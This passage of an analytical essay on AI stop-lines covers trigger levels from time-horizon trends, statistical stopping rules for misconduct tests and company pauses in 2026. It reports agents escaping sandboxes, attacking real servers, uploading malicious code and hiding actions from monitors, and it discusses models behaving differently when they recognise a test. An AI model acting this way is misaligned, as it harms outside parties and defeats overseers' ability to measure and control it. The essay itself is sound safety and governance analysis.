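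The figures Faisal relays from that update, a horizon of about a working week and a doubling time of 3.6 months, allow a rough check of the formula, which gives a trigger level of 59 hours. An agent with a horizon of 40 hours would cross that level in about two months, measure 71 hours at the next quarterly test and reach 86 hours by the time work halted. Even if every reading were too low by a factor of 2.5, its true horizon at that point would be 216 hours, well short of 320.

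### How large the error factor should be

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, gives some support for a factor of 2.5. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although the people who attempted it worked at different speeds and some failed. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the growth part of the formula looks more reliable than the horizon estimates it applies to.

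A factor of 2.5 is still too small for some agents. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 extended to 5.5 times METR's estimate. Only the upper side matters here, because the aim is to avoid missing an agent that is more capable than it looks. Lee quotes METR's David Rein stressing that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

| Doubling time | Growth in four months | Trigger level with error factor 2.5 | Trigger level with error factor 5.5 |
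|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 4.0 | 32 hours | 15 hours |
| 89 days | 2.6 | 50 hours | 23 hours |
| 3.6 months | 2.2 | 59 hours | 27 hours |
| 4 months | 2.0 | 64 hours | 29 hours |
| 8 months | 1.4 | 91 hours | 41 hours |

The growth factor may be too high or too low. Naam argues that on OpenAI's real research tasks, the horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. If that slower growth is what matters for danger, the bottom row would be closer to the truth. The top row allows for research that speeds up, and thezvi notes that METR found no sign of bottlenecks that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further.

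Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed horizons for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A trend that includes this flat range may exaggerate growth at longer horizons. This would make the trigger level too low, which is the safer mistake, but few tasks are long enough to show how difficulty changes between 50 and 320 hours.

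A wide margin means halting months early. With a four-month doubling time, an agent whose measured horizon of 64 hours is correct would take more than nine months to reach 320 hours, and the error factor alone accounts for over five of those months. Testing more often is much less of a burden than halting that early. With monthly tests and a week to react, the growth factor falls to 1.24 and the trigger level rises from 64 hours to 103. Tests can also be tied to training rather than run at fixed intervals, for example after each set increase in compute, so that a sudden burst of training doesn't go untested.

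Google's early-warning threshold for cyberattacks works something like a trigger level. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) report in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview passed it. Google said that later versions might reach the critical level within a few months and sped up its work on safeguards. The warning left time to prepare, as a trigger level should, but it didn't require a halt. Newman and colleagues want adequate safety margins too, but they object that Google alone decided where to set the threshold, whether the model had crossed it and what to do next.

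### Tripwires, limit evals and early warnings

The margin formula is no help in choosing which capabilities deserve a line. Karnofsky proposes five criteria for the tripwires in if-then commitments:

- There is a plausible account of how the capability would put society at risk.
- Reducing the risk to a low level could require difficult safeguards.
- Without them, there is a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion in damage, or a nontrivial likelihood of more than $100 billion.
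- The description is clear enough to guide the design of a test.
- The capability might emerge fairly soon.

The criterion about difficult safeguards makes sense because a developer that can easily remove a risk should do so without waiting for a tripwire. The damage criterion could supply a definition of "severe harm" for the calculation above. For scale, the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. But "substantial" and "nontrivial" still need numbers. Karnofsky presents his tripwires as a sketch and discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

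Karnofsky also sketches limit evals, the hardest tests he considers practical, for risks other than weapons. For cyberattacks, experts like those in a mid-level state programme would use the model to try attacks as difficult as those of the best programmes, against organisations that had agreed to take part. For automated AI research, testers would give the agent the real work of researchers and engineers, although some of it could take months to judge.

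If an agent passes a limit eval, no harder test is available to show that it lacks the capability. Karnofsky concludes that developers should then assume a strong possibility that it does have it, and act accordingly. A line on time horizons needs the same rule. If an agent succeeds at the longest tasks available and testers can't find an upper bound, it should count as having crossed the line. Otherwise a developer could take an agent past a 64-hour line undetected because nobody had built a 64-hour task. The rule would also give developers a reason to pay for longer tests.

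Limit evals are too slow and costly to run monthly, so Karnofsky suggests cheaper tests of skills that an agent would need in order to pass. Suppose a 320-hour project has five essential stages. An agent that completes one of them only 20% of the time can't finish the project more often than that, provided that it gets as many retries in the test as it would in the project. Failing the cheaper test is therefore strong evidence that the agent is below the line. Passing is weaker evidence that it is above the line, because an agent that completes each stage 90% of the time would finish all five only 59% of the time if the stages were independent, and less often if early mistakes made later stages harder. An agent that passes the cheaper test should therefore take the full test, and only passing the full test should trigger a halt.

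All these tests also depend on elicitation. For persuasion, Karnofsky would challenge experts to find the best way of using the AI, then compare the cost per changed vote with that of conventional campaigns. Elicitation will still fall somewhat short, which always makes the agent look weaker than it is, so the formula should include a separate allowance for this. If experts think better tools could raise a horizon by half within the next few months, the 64-hour trigger level should fall to 43 hours. Testers could base the allowance on how much better harnesses have raised scores in the past.

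### What the experts surveyed agreed on

In autumn 2024, researchers from Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI surveyed experts on how thresholds should work (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). They invited 268 members of an OECD network and 111 AI researchers outside it, and 166 of the 379 took part. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement), though not everyone answered every question.

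| Statement | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds | 1.54 |
| Thresholds should be future-proof | 1.47 |
| Thresholds should account for uncertainties | 1.38 |
| Developers should pause while a system exceeds a red line | 1.27 |
| Developers should pause if a system exceeds a capability threshold and they lack adequate safeguards | 0.83 |
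| Thresholds should be numbers or numerical ranges | 0.62 |
| Capability thresholds should follow from risk thresholds | 0.54 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The respondents strongly supported outside verification, which is also one of the tests of model independence. They were lukewarm about deriving capability thresholds from a tolerable level of risk, with private-sector respondents averaging −0.08 and the others 0.70. They were also divided on whether thresholds should be numerical, and 32% neither agreed nor disagreed, the largest neutral share for any statement.

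Support for pausing development depended on the conditions specified. The general statement that capability thresholds should determine whether to pause averaged only 0.50 and was among the most divisive in the survey. Agreement was higher when the statement specified that safeguards were inadequate, and higher still for red lines, defined in the survey as capabilities unacceptable whatever the safeguards.

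Schuett and colleagues call their results suggestive. They did not ask whether thresholds are a good tool, and they acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds are. The answers also predate the incidents of 2026, which may have changed some minds about pausing.

### Words or numbers

The respondents had some reason to hesitate over numbers. In the 320-hour example, suppose the estimates of the attempt rate, the chance of escape and the chance of harm could each be wrong by a factor of three. If the errors are independent, the combined error is about sevenfold, and the danger level could be anywhere from about 100 to 1,000 hours. The error factor of 2.5 allows only for mistakes in measuring the agent, so it doesn't cover this uncertainty. Using 100 hours as the danger level would lower the trigger level from 64 hours to 20.

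A company could reasonably decline to name a figure in these circumstances. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy in which Anthropic lists capabilities that might need stronger safeguards but sets no thresholds for them. The company promises continuing assessments and says it will decide on thresholds in a later version. This avoids false precision, but such a promise never obliges the company to halt. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight, and that limits set in advance make this harder.

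A numerical threshold narrows disputes without ending them. People still disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed its twofold line on research speed, but they are disagreeing about a measurement. If the company had promised only to act on a "dramatic acceleration", they would also have to argue about what that phrase means.

The trigger level should therefore be a number even if the danger level is only a range. A speed limit of 50 doesn't imply that 51 is dangerous. Drivers and police need to know which speeds are legal, and a developer and its examiner likewise need to know which results cross the stop-line. The people who set the stop-line should publish the whole range for the danger level and explain why they started from one part of it. A trigger described in words is more suitable when it's unclear what to measure, as with power-seeking.

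### Revising a line without retreating

In the survey, "future-proof" meant that thresholds should be updated frequently. So respondents wanted frequent changes to a process they thought conflicts of interest could influence. Karnofsky also expects developers to begin with educated guesses and refine them, since thorough research could take years. But a developer will be most eager to refine a line when its agent is about to cross it.

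It helps to keep the tolerable risk fixed and let the other inputs change with the evidence. If 1 in 10,000 was the right limit last year, an impressive new agent is no reason to accept 1 in 1,000. But a near miss may show that containment is weaker than the experts assumed, a new trend may shorten the doubling time, or better defences may reduce the harm that an escaped agent could do. Anthropic's policy allows for this last possibility, suggesting that defensive uses of a capability might make stronger safeguards unnecessary. If the calculation is published, anyone who proposes a new line has to name the input that changed and give evidence for the change.

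A change in the test should be treated differently from a change in the world. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%, so an agent measured at 50 hours would instead measure 64 to 74. If the new method measures task length more accurately, the agent was always closer to the danger level than it seemed, and the 64-hour line should not move. But if METR only switches to a different set of tasks that is no more accurate, testers should score the same agents on both sets and scale the line by the ratio of the results.

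Stricter changes can take effect at once, because a mistaken one causes delay and is easy to reverse. Loosening the line should require approval from an outside body and a waiting period, perhaps six months, during which the old line still applies. Even after the change, an agent that had already crossed the old line should still have to meet the original unlock condition. A developer would then gain nothing by asking for a higher number after seeing its own test result.

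## Stopping early or finishing the measurement

A trigger level sets the point where work should halt, but testers still have to find out which side of it an agent is on. When the line concerns conduct, each additional test run gives the agent another chance to break into something or deceive someone. If testers cut the test short, they may never learn whether the agent had crossed the line. They can make a false stop, halting an agent that was on the safe side, or a missed stop, letting through one that wasn't.

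Our example is an invented line at one forbidden act per 100 runs of a fixed set of tasks. We assume for now that the runs are independent and that testers notice every forbidden act.

### How many runs it takes to clear an agent

An agent exactly at the line has a 99% chance of a clean run, meaning one without a forbidden act. Its chance of n clean runs in a row is 0.99ⁿ. To say with 95% confidence that an agent is below the line, testers need enough clean runs to bring that chance down to 5%:

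> 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

They therefore need 299 runs without an incident. A hundred would be weak evidence, because an agent whose incident rate is exactly at the line has a 37% chance of completing a hundred runs without one.

The cautious rule is to halt at the first forbidden act. Over 299 runs, it fails to stop only 5% of agents that misbehave at the limit of once in 100 runs, but it also halts many that are far safer. An agent that misbehaves once in 1,000 runs, a tenth of the limit, has a 74% chance of completing 300 runs without a forbidden act (0.999³⁰⁰), so the rule wrongly stops it 26% of the time. If the developer repeats the test every quarter, the chance of at least one false stop in a year is about 70%.

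Testers can avoid most of these false stops by allowing one or two forbidden acts, but then they need more runs for the same confidence, 473 if they allow one act and 628 if they allow two. An agent with a true rate of 1% would commit about six forbidden acts on average in 628 runs, which may be acceptable on a simulated network but hardly on a real one.

### Why an early halt exaggerates the rate

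Suppose testers halt at the first forbidden act, on run N, and report the rate as 1/N. An act on run 20 gives 5%. If the true rate is p, the chance that the first act comes on run n is p(1−p)ⁿ⁻¹, so the average estimate is:

> E[1/N] = Σ (1/n) × p(1−p)ⁿ⁻¹ = (p / (1−p)) × Σ (1−p)ⁿ/n
>
> Since Σ xⁿ/n = −ln(1−x), this equals −p ln p / (1−p)

When the true rate is 1%, the average estimate is 0.01 × 4.605 / 0.99, or 4.65%. When the true rate is 0.1%, the average estimate is 0.69%, almost seven times the true rate. Most of the error comes from the few series that halt very early. At a true rate of 1%, fewer than one series in ten ends within ten runs, but they contribute 2.9 of the 4.65 percentage points.

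Testers can show the problem by reporting a confidence interval. After a first act on run 20, the 95% interval for the rate runs from 0.13% to 17.6%, so the agent could be well below the line or far above it. Testers can also remove the bias by waiting for a second act. If it comes on run N, the estimate 1/(N−1) is correct on average.

Overestimating the danger at a halt makes whatever the developer does next look more effective than it is. Suppose an agent with a true misconduct rate of 1% halts with the average estimate of 4.65%. The developer retrains it, the retraining has no effect, and a full test then gives a result near 1%. The developer can now claim to have cut misconduct by almost four-fifths. The estimate made at the halt should therefore never be the baseline for judging a repair.

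### Wald's sequential test

In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald published a test that updates the evidence after every observation and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on certifying the reliability of agents, notes that Wald's test needs far fewer observations on average than a test with a fixed sample size.

Wald's test here compares a safe agent, which commits a forbidden act in 0.1% of runs, with a dangerous one, which does so in 1%, and allows a 5% chance of error in each direction. A forbidden act is ten times as likely if the agent is dangerous, so it adds ln 10 = 2.303 to a running score. A clean run is slightly less likely if the agent is dangerous, so it adds ln(0.990/0.999) = −0.00905. Testers halt the agent if the score reaches ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.944 and clear it if the score falls to −2.944.

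One act isn't enough to trigger a halt, since its score of 2.303 is below the limit of 2.944. Two acts raise the score to 4.605, and it stays above the limit until 183 clean runs have lowered it. With no acts, the score reaches −2.944 after 326 clean runs.

| Forbidden acts so far | Halt if the latest came by run | Clear the agent at run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No halt | 326 |
| 1 | No halt | 581 |
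| 2 | 185 | 837 |
| 3 | 440 | 1,092 |

The next table compares this test with the two simpler rules. It includes the average number of acts the dangerous agent commits before the test ends.

| Rule | False stops at 0.1% | Missed stops at 1% | Average forbidden acts at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt at the first act, clear after 299 clean runs | 26% | 5% | 1.0 |
| Complete 628 runs, halt if there were three or more acts | 3% | 5% | 6.3 |
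| Wald's test | 2% | 5% | 2.5 |

Wald's test avoids nearly all the false stops, but it lets a dangerous agent commit one or two extra forbidden acts. It takes about 410 runs on average for the safe agent and 250 for the dangerous one. It gives no clear answer for agents in between. An agent with a rate of about 0.4% is roughly as likely to get one result as the other and may need a long test, so the rule should also cap the number of runs and treat an undecided result as a halt.

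### Checking results along the way

Wald's guarantee holds only if testers follow his boundaries. Testers who instead halt whenever the observed rate looks too high will make many more errors. An agent with a true rate of 0.1% has only about a 0.03% chance of showing an observed rate above 1% at the end of 300 runs. But the chance that its observed rate exceeds 1% at some point during those runs is about 10%, because a single act in the first 99 runs is enough. In *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, Holmes and Walker (2026) point out more generally that interim checks invalidate the error guarantees of ordinary tests.

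Group-sequential designs deal with this by fixing a small number of checks in advance and requiring stronger evidence at each than a single test would. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) cites Stuart Pocock's 1977 paper on such designs for clinical trials. Five checks at the usual 5% level would raise the total chance of a false alarm to about 14%, so each check must be stricter to keep the total at 5%. For the invented line, testers could check after 200, 400 and 628 runs, and halt if they had found two or more forbidden acts by the first check or three or more by either later one. This keeps both kinds of error below 5%, and a dangerous agent fails the first check about 60% of the time.

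A drawback of group-sequential designs is that nobody acts between checks. They make most sense when each result requires expert judgement, such as when people must read long transcripts to decide what an agent did. If software can recognise a forbidden act immediately, there is little reason to wait for the next check.

Anytime-valid tests let people check the results after every run and stop whenever they like, for any reason. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains them using a bettor. Suppose the bettor starts with $1 and wagers that the agent is dangerous, in a game that is fair if the agent's rate of forbidden acts is 0.1%. In a fair game, the chance of ever holding $20 is at most 1 in 20, so if the bettor reaches $20, either something unlikely has happened or the agent isn't safe. With the best bet for this example, a forbidden act multiplies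 the money by 10 and a clean run multiplies it by 0.991, so two forbidden acts within 179 runs are enough to reach $20.

That is almost the same as Wald's limit of 185 runs, and *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* shows that the best bet against a known alternative reproduces his test exactly. The difference matters when a test ends for an unplanned reason, such as an exhausted budget or an accident in another laboratory, because the bettor's winnings up to then are still valid evidence. To clear an agent, a second bettor wagers that the agent's rate is below 1%, and reaches $20 after 332 clean runs.

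Some anytime-valid methods need far more runs than the bet. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a bound that holds for any violation rate, and testing stops once the rate is clearly above or below a limit. For a 1% line at 95% confidence, its formula requires about 32,300 clean runs, almost a hundred times as many as the bet. The number is so high because the bound must also hold for rates near 50%, where results vary much more than they do near 1%. A stop-line should therefore name the exact test, since "95% confidence at any time" could mean 332 runs or 32,300.

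Tools that save computing time need similar care. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, software that ends an evaluation when its estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. On public benchmarks, it cut 57% to 97% of planned runs without affecting the scores. But AISI warns that stopping is most dangerous when successes are rare. A hundred runs without misbehaviour produce a stable estimate of zero, even if the agent would have misbehaved on the next run. The software requires more data when the estimated rate is below 1%.

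### What clinical trials teach

Medical researchers have faced a similar conflict for decades. If a new drug seems to be killing patients, continuing the trial may be unethical, but a few early deaths may also be due to chance. Large trials therefore often have an independent monitoring committee, whose members have no stake in the drug. They see the interim results, but the company and the treating doctors do not. The committee recommends stopping or continuing according to rules it agreed on before the trial began.

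A committee of this kind would suit agent testing. If outsiders alone could see the running count, a developer couldn't rewrite the instructions after the first forbidden act or abandon the test if it was going badly. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) models product approval in a similar way. After each trial, a company decides whether to run another or withdraw, and the regulator's guarantee against error holds whenever the company stops.

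Trials also provide evidence that early stopping distorts results. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials that stopped early because a treatment seemed to work with 424 trials that studied the same questions but did not stop early. The relative risk in the trials that stopped early was 0.71 times that in the others. If the completed trials found that a treatment cut deaths by 20%, those that stopped early would suggest a cut of about 43%. The exaggeration was largest in trials with few events. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because trials continue when their early results are unluckily weak, but the direction of the bias matches what the formula for 1/N predicts.

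Agent runs differ from clinical trials in ways that limit the analogy. Patients consent to a trial and may benefit from it, whereas the owner of a server that an agent breaks into has neither consented nor benefited. A trial's harm falls mostly on the people enrolled in it, but an agent on the open internet can reach anyone. Unlike a drug, an agent may behave differently when it is observed, and it may leave instructions for later runs, which patients rarely do for one another. Because monitoring committees meet every few months and an agent can do serious damage in an hour, a committee should write the halting rule and review its results, and software should carry out the halt.

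### When another run is worth the risk

More testing is useful for a stop-line only if it could change the decision. A rule can compare that benefit with the harm the test may do:

> Continue if (expected further acts × expected harm per act) < (expected cost of deciding now − expected cost of deciding after the test)

Suppose experts thought an agent equally likely to be safe, committing a forbidden act in 0.1% of runs, or dangerous, committing one in 1% of runs. The first 100 runs then contain one forbidden act. That act is strong evidence of danger, and even after counting the 99 clean runs as evidence of safety, there is an 80% chance that the agent is dangerous. If a false stop costs $10 million in delay and a missed stop costs $50 million in damage, halting now has an expected cost of about $2 million, which is a 20% chance of losing $10 million. Clearing the agent now has an expected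 cost of about $40 million.

The alternative is to continue for up to 400 more runs and halt at the next forbidden act. A safe agent completes these runs without a forbidden act 67% of the time, and a dangerous one 2% of the time. The expected cost of the decision falls to about $1.4 million, so the information is worth roughly $600,000. The extra runs would produce 0.85 forbidden acts on average, so continuing is worthwhile if the expected harm per act is below about $700,000. The harm is almost certainly below that on a simulated network, but it may not be if the agent can reach a hospital's records.

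A shorter test can be useless. If the testers planned only 200 more runs and all of them were clean, there would still be a 40% chance that the agent was dangerous. Halting the agent would still have a lower expected loss than clearing it, so the developer would halt it whatever the test found.

The result depends heavily on the invented costs. A developer that valued a delay at $100 million instead of $10 million could use the same calculation to justify the 400 runs even if each act caused almost $15 million of harm. The people who set the stop-line should therefore do this calculation before the test, using outside estimates, and give testers only the resulting rule.

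Even a perfect test is worth at most about $2 million here, because that is the expected cost of halting immediately, but the harm from one more act is not limited to that amount.

### One event or a sequential rule

This difference justifies two tiers of stopping rule. If an act could do irreversible harm, one event should be enough to halt. Once an agent has entered a stranger's system or published malicious code, the outcome depends on people the developer doesn't control, and nobody can recall data that others have copied. In this tier the act itself crosses the line, so the 26% rate of false stops, which comes from treating one act as evidence about a rate, doesn't apply. An examiner only has to establish whether the act happened, and can do that after the halt.

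A sequential rule suits precursors that stay contained, such as attacks on simulated targets or escape attempts that the developer's own safeguards block, because they reveal a dangerous tendency without harming anyone outside. Wald's test can also finish quickly when an agent is far above the stop-line. At the rates Help Net Security gives for AISI's supply-chain simulation, GPT-6 Astra would complete its second attack after about 7 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol after about 32, so testers would rarely need all 185 runs.

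The sequential tier applies only if the agent is actually contained. In four incidents, misconfigured tests let Claude models enter outside systems. According to Anthropic's assessment, the prompts had told the models they had no internet access. Testers believed these runs belonged in the sequential tier, but they belonged in the one-event tier. Testers should therefore check the isolation before each series and halt the series if the agent contacts any outside system, even if it does no harm.

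### Halting the live run and repeating it in isolation

A halt should start by cutting the agent's network access rather than deleting the agent, which would destroy evidence. Testers then need to save the full transcript, the state of the machines, the exact version of the model and harness, and any accounts or files that the agent created elsewhere. When AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system on 28 July 2026, it terminated every run and isolated the relevant machines within an hour of the alert. It later worked with the software platform GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind.

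Old records can matter months later. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it identified a set that the search had missed, which included a fourth incident from January. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else of similar severity. If Anthropic had kept only the runs that looked suspicious at the time, it might never have found the January incident.

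Researchers can also use saved transcripts to repeat part of a run without repeating the harm. They restart the model from a chosen point, change some of the evidence it sees, and check whether it acts differently. One of Anthropic's internal models had stopped its attack as soon as it realised that its target was real. When researchers restarted it, it continued the attack in most of the repetitions, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

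Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded malicious code to a public software repository, gave a different result. Stronger signs that the internet was real made it more likely to acknowledge that it might cause harm but did not clearly change what it did. Only an explicit statement that it had reached a live host on the public internet stopped it from uploading the code by the original route. A reminder to stay in scope stopped it 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, and 40% of the time when three turns had passed since. More live runs, however many, would not have separated these causes as well.

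Restarting a transcript has limits, however. The transcript contains the model's earlier misconduct, which the model may simply continue, and the simulated responses to its actions are imperfect. Repetitions from the same point also resemble one another, so 50 of them provide much less evidence than 50 new runs.

Anthropic therefore also rebuilt the situation from the start. In the replication, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These figures can't be compared directly with a limit of 1%, because the replication puts the model into a situation that seldom arises. The overall rate depends on both steps:

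> overall rate = share of runs that reach the situation × share of those in which the agent acts

If one ordinary run in 80 reaches the situation and the agent then acts 80% of the time, its overall rate is 1%. Testers can measure the 80% rate in isolation, but they have to estimate the one-in-80 rate from ordinary records.

### If the agent recognises the test

Isolation loses much of its value if the agent can tell that it is in a test. An agent that misbehaves in 1% of real runs, but recognises 80% of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, would misbehave in only 0.2% of tests. It would have a 55% chance of completing 299 clean runs, compared with the 5% that testers intended. They would need 1,497 clean runs to restore their 95% confidence, and they could calculate that number only if they knew how often the agent had recognised the test.

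A model's belief that its environment is simulated is a poor reason to discount a forbidden act, because the belief can be wrong. In Anthropic's replication, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Transformer reports AISI's caveat that GPT-6 Astra often considers this possibility too. AISI adds that in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly stated that parts of a real environment were simulated before acting outside their scope.

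Testers also cannot simply discard the runs in which an agent says it has noticed the test. In the incident, Mythos 5 clearly labelled about 1% of the evidence as real, but separate copies of it, shown the evidence one piece at a time, judged 79% to be real. Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm about twice as often when told its answer was private. Both results suggest that what an agent says it believes depends on more than the evidence. It is better to measure how an agent's behaviour changes as the setting becomes more realistic, and to treat a large change as a failed measurement.

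### The 122 runs of July 2026

AISI's July series shows what these problems look like with real counts, once each rate has a confidence interval.

| | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven models | 10 of 122 | 8.2% | 4.0% to 14.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 20.9% | 10.0% to 36.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 0.1% to 14.9% |
| The other five models | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |

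The whole series and Mythos 5 are clearly above a 1% line. The result for Sol doesn't show whether it is above or below the line. The 44 clean runs from the other five models are too few to show that those models are below it, even if all five are treated as one.

The intervals are probably too narrow, because they assume independent runs and some agents reused an earlier agent's accounts. The rates also mix fair tasks with ones that seemed impossible, because AISI misconfigured the instructions in some runs and the agent wrongly believed it couldn't solve the task within its intended scope. The halt adds little bias with this many events. Even if the tenth event had ended the series, the corrected estimate would be 9/121, or 7.4%.

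If AISI had stopped at the first event, the series would have ended after about 12 runs on average, or fewer than two per model, assuming that the events were spread at random. The estimate 1/N would have averaged 22%, and there is a 90% chance that Sol's one bad run would not have happened. AISI would have known that an agent could target real people, but not that nearly all the actions came from one model. It might also have blamed the faulty instructions, but in the full series, agents behaved similarly in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. The reuse of accounts by later agents could hardly have appeared.

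Wald's test would have halted the pooled series at the second event, after about 24 runs on average, and correctly found the rate too high. The other 98 runs were valuable for explaining the behaviour but weren't needed for the decision to stop. Because the agents were acting against real people, stopping at the second event would still have been too late.

The behaviour began on 25 July, but nobody noticed until the 28th, when general security monitoring picked up traffic through Tor, a network that disguises where data comes from. AISI therefore never chose knowledge over caution. It has since said that it is introducing monitoring that can block such actions while an evaluation runs. Its list of later work includes the September simulation of supply-chain attacks and an October investigation into why Mythos 5 pursued the July attack. Anthropic plans its own assessment of the transcripts.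 Saved records and simulations could therefore have supplied much of what an immediate halt would have left unknown, but they would not have shown how often the other models would have targeted real people if the series had continued.

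## What halts, who decides and when work resumes

AISI ended its July 2026 runs quickly, but the same models could have started again the next day with the same access. A stop-line has to specify which activity halts, who may restart it and what they must show first.

### How much work a halt covers

From narrow to broad, a developer can halt:

1. One run. The agent loses its network access and testers save the record, while other copies of the model keep working.
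2. Tool use. The model may still answer questions but can't run code or reach other systems.
3. A class of training, such as reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model for success at tasks.
4. Use of the model inside the company, including in research on its successor.
5. Release to customers.
6. The next pretraining run, which produces a new base model.

A broader halt doesn't always include the narrower ones. A company can hold back a release while its own researchers keep using the model, and it can postpone pretraining while RL on existing models continues. The halt should stop whatever increases the measured danger. Reaching a perplexity limit should end pretraining, because pretraining lowers perplexity. If an agent has broken into someone else's server, tool use has to stop first. A stop-line on time horizons should cover internal use if the worry is that agents will speed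 up AI research.

Halting one run is rarely enough when the problem comes from the model itself. OpenAI describes a model built for long tasks that often looked for ways to act outside its sandbox in situations where earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user. The model would presumably do the same in its next run.

### The pauses and delays of 2026

OpenAI's halts grew broader over the summer. Immediately after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code. In August it disclosed a two-week pause in RL on its latest models intended for deployment. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), engineers used the time to harden and attack-test the research environments and to expand monitoring. The largest planned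 RL run stayed on hold after the two weeks while OpenAI used smaller runs to gather more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model does what its developers intend. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* also attributes these measures to preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity.

The September pause was broader still. After a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (thezvi,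 *AI #196*).

Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company then moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It wanted time to improve security and alignment, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) notes that no security incident, or credible concern of one, prompted the decision.

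Anthropic's six-week postponement was longer than OpenAI's pauses, but they can't be compared by length because the companies halted different things. OpenAI stopped work under way on its strongest models, while Anthropic postponed one activity and continued doing research and training its existing models.

### How the September pause ended

OpenAI restarted RL and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. It had said it would wait until it was confident in additional safeguards, a condition only OpenAI could judge.

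OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how the company moved this work into an offline environment and had its strongest models attack the boundaries. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and badly configured services, escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the grounds for restarting: OpenAI had fixed what the agents found, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and found no way to get online that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their actions from its monitors.

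That is a modest standard, because it allows a route out to remain as long as the route takes effort to find or monitors can see it. Finding several holes also suggests that others remain. The evidence would be more convincing if a second attack on the repaired system, using at least as much computing power as the first, found no way out. OpenAI now attacks its own containment continuously, so it may already have such results.

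There was little outside confirmation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. These may not be the flaws OpenAI's own agents found. Training had already been running for three weeks when OpenAI announced the restart.

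### Promises to halt

Companies decided on these halts as events unfolded. Their written promises would matter most when a company would rather continue, but those promises are weak so far.

OpenAI promises to halt at its Critical level only until it has specified safeguards that would meet the required standard. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* calls this a built-in escape hatch, because specifying a safeguard is much easier than demonstrating that it works. If OpenAI decided that a Critical model needs a monitor that catches 95 of 100 planted acts of sabotage, writing down that requirement would end the halt, even if its best monitor caught only 60.

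OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* offers a partial answer, since it also requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk while a Critical model is still in development. On this reading, the developer may restart once it has specified the safeguards but must have them working as it proceeds. The word "sufficiently" is then the weak point. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't state any level of assurance, and that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. The decision also stays inside the company. A Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

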